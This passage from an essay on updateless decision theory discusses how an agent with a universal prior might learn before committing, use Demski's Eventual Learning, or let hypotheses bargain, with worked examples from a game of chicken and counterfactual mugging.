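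It can also be hard to distinguish discovering a principle from reacting to evidence. Suppose Alice starts thinking about evolution only because her opponent has dared. She should ask whether she would have accepted the same principle, and derived the same figure from it, if she had thought of it before the game. Even if she would have, a normal opponent may have chosen which arguments she would hear, just as he could choose which crazy types to describe.

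A better principle may not help a particular neglected hypothesis either. A norm with a thousand bits of arbitrary exceptions would need an enormous increase in weight. Alice could provide this by choosing a different reference machine, but she could favor any other norm in the same way. She would need a reason to think that this norm is more common than its length suggests, such as a theory of how societies come to adopt it.

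Schipper (2025) models an agent that is not fully confident in its prior. The agent has several candidate priors and a second-order belief about how probable each is, and it uses the most probable one. When it becomes aware of an event, it revises the candidates and its second-order belief together, and may switch to a different candidate. So an agent with only a slight preference for one prior can abandon it after having a new idea. But this change depends on growing awareness, so an agent whose prior already includes every computable hypothesis would need some other reason to lose confidence in the universal prior.

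### Learning before committing

An agent could instead gather background knowledge before becoming updateless. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to add background knowledge to a universal prior, though they are concerned with prediction, not updateless choice. One is to treat the knowledge as earlier observations and condition on it. The other is to give it to the reference machine as an extra input, as with the knowledge of English.

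Conditioning first would help Alice a great deal. Suppose she watches 1,000 drivers play against someone known to always dare, and 200 of them dare anyway. This is far more evidence than she needs to overcome a 20-bit difference, so she now expects about one driver in five to be crazy. If she then becomes updateless, she plans to give way. But a norm keeps its negligible weight if none of those drivers followed it and nothing else she has observed supports it.

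Conditioning would also free an agent on Earth from Lizard World, because it would already have ruled out being among lizards.

The drawback is that the agent loses deals that depend on what it has already learned. Suppose Omega tosses its coin at noon, it lands tails, and the agent learns this at 12:05. If the agent became updateless at 11:55, its prior probability of heads is 1/2. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays the $100. If it became updateless at 12:10, after conditioning on the toss, its prior probability of heads is zero. Paying then has an expected value of −$100, so the agent refuses.

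Both agents use the same updateless rule and differ only in when they adopted it. The later agent would still pay in a mugging that depends on a coin tossed at one o'clock, because it hadn't learned the result of that toss when it committed. It might also pay in the mugging that depends on the noon toss if its information was poor. If the report of tails was only 98 per cent reliable, heads would have a probability of 2 per cent, and paying would have an expected value of 0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $100, or $102.

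Conditioning on the knowledge rules out worlds in which the agent's knowledge would have been different, while providing it as an extra input only changes the lengths of those worlds' encodings. This difference matters for an updateless agent, which can also care about those worlds. Rathmanner and Hutter nevertheless consider the two methods nearly equivalent in theory, because both use the knowledge to simplify the explanation of what comes next.

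Suppose the agent's input is "the coin landed tails". The hypothesis that this input is true is short, but so is the hypothesis that it is false. If the second is three bits longer, heads has a probability of 1/9. Paying still has an expected value of about $1,022, so the agent pays.

An agent could use this difference by taking languages and ideas as inputs without conditioning on facts about the world it is in. With English as an input, a one-page norm would still need about 3,000 bits, which is far too many. But if the input were a library that described a million norms, picking one would take only about 20 bits. If about 131,000 of them required Alice to give way, their combined weight would change her plan, as in the earlier example. A norm that nobody had written down would gain much less.

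In both methods, the agent has to decide how much to learn before it commits. Conditioning on more facts lets it correct more of its weights but also rules out more branches it could have made deals with. Waiting is also risky, because in a race another driver may commit first.

### Updating in the end

Demski proposes a compromise called Eventual Learning, in which the agent acts on older beliefs but keeps updating them. Let P_t be the agent's initial prior updated on everything it has observed up to time t. At time t, the agent chooses updatelessly, using P_f(t) as its prior. The function f never decreases and grows without limit, so the agent eventually updates on every fact it observes.

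For example, suppose the agent always uses the beliefs it would have had ten weeks earlier. In the repeated mugging, where every payment depends on the same coin toss, the agent learns in week 1 that the coin fell tails, but the prior it uses doesn't reflect this until week 11. It pays ten times, for a total of $1,000, and then stops.

If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent pays every time, because its prior never includes the latest toss. So a delay can preserve deals about recent events while ending those about old ones. With no delay, f(t) equals t, and the agent satisfies the definition by updating on everything immediately, so it never pays.

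Eventual Learning would give any hypothesis more influence if enough evidence for it accumulated. A 1,000-bit norm could regain influence after Alice had dealt with its followers for long enough, even if they were the only people who made a particular demand. A single game would be over before the evidence entered her prior, so she would still crash. In a long series of games, a normal opponent might also keep daring until she took his early dares as evidence that he was crazy, if the later gains were worth the early crashes.

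The critic in Demski's dialogue objects that the agent isn't consistent over time. Suppose that in the repeated mugging, Omega comes once a week for a hundred weeks. By the initial prior, always paying is worth $495,000, while paying only ten times is worth $49,500. Before the toss, the agent would therefore want to commit itself to paying every time. If it could rewrite its own decision rule, it would have a reason to remove Eventual Learning.

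Demski replied that nobody had proved that updateless agents keep their own rule either. Such a proof would be a tiling theorem, which shows that an agent's properties persist from one version of the agent to the next. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They examine the conditions under which such properties persist, and an agent with a universal prior would still have to meet those conditions before it could rely on the results.

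An agent could also keep the original updateless rule and restrict its prior so that old branches eventually stop affecting its choices. The critic says this would be delusional unless reality also restricts the connections between branches. Demski concedes for the sake of argument that reality doesn't. But he compares the restriction to assuming that an environment has no deadly traps, as people do when they study how agents learn by exploring, although nobody thinks the world is free of them. He also suspects that an agent with limited computing power can believe in only finitely many such connections at a time.

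Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* agrees that an agent can't both learn and always act on its prior, but suggests that it rely on its prior for physical facts and learn about logical ones. Such an agent would presumably stop paying Omega over a digit of π but might keep paying over a coin flip. This wouldn't help Alice, because whether her opponent is crazy is a physical fact.

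### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent could also let its hypotheses bargain over a policy instead of adding up expected utilities with fixed weights. Demski credits this suggestion to Scott Garrabrant and a writer called Diffractor. In Nash bargaining, each party measures its gain against what it would get without an agreement, and the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains. The weights of the hypotheses then depend partly on the bargain.

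In Demski's example, you have $500, and Omega will ask you for $100 five times, all based on a single coin toss. For each payment you would make on tails, you would receive $10,000 on heads. The parties are the heads branch and the tails branch, and both end up with nothing if they don't agree.

| Times you pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
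| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best bargain is to pay twice. An agent that maximised expected money would pay all five times, since each payment is worth $4,950 on average. An agent that bargains gives up some of this expected money to avoid being ruined in the branch where it pays.

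The result depends heavily on what happens if the branches don't reach an agreement. If each branch kept its $500, the tails branch could only lose by paying, so it would always refuse. Demski recognises that in an ordinary counterfactual mugging, the branch that pays gets nothing in return. He imagines that this branch might agree as part of a larger bargain, but admits that the idea still needs to be worked out.

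Bargaining could give a neglected hypothesis a great deal of influence or almost none. Suppose the hypotheses about Alice's opponent bargain over whether she should plan to dare or give way. Each plan is scored by raising each hypothesis's gain to the power of its prior probability and multiplying the results. If we measure gains from the utility of a crash, crashing is worth 0, giving way is worth 9 and avoiding any loss is worth 10. Daring leads to a crash if the opponent is crazy, so that hypothesis gains 0 and the whole product is 0. Giving way gains 9 under every hypothesis, so its product is 9. Alice therefore gives way even if the probability of a crazy opponent is one in 10^301.

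If we instead set the zero point one unit below a crash, the three outcomes are worth 1, 10 and 11. Alice then gives way only if the probability of a crazy opponent is above about 4 per cent. This threshold is lower than the 10 per cent that expected utility requires, but far above one in a million.

We could avoid depending on tiny weights by giving every hypothesis equal bargaining power. But equal shares are impossible with infinitely many hypotheses. Even with a finite number, a hypothesis would gain power if we split it into several that made the same predictions. An agent that only adds up expected utilities doesn't have this problem, because splitting a hypothesis leaves its total weight unchanged.

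Demski also asks whether bargaining could justify mostly ignoring Lizard World, because a hypothesis that constrains the agent's behavior in so many other branches is too greedy. This might free an agent on Earth from the lizards' influence. But a long fairness norm might also constrain behavior across many branches, so the same rule could remove influence that Alice had hoped to restore.
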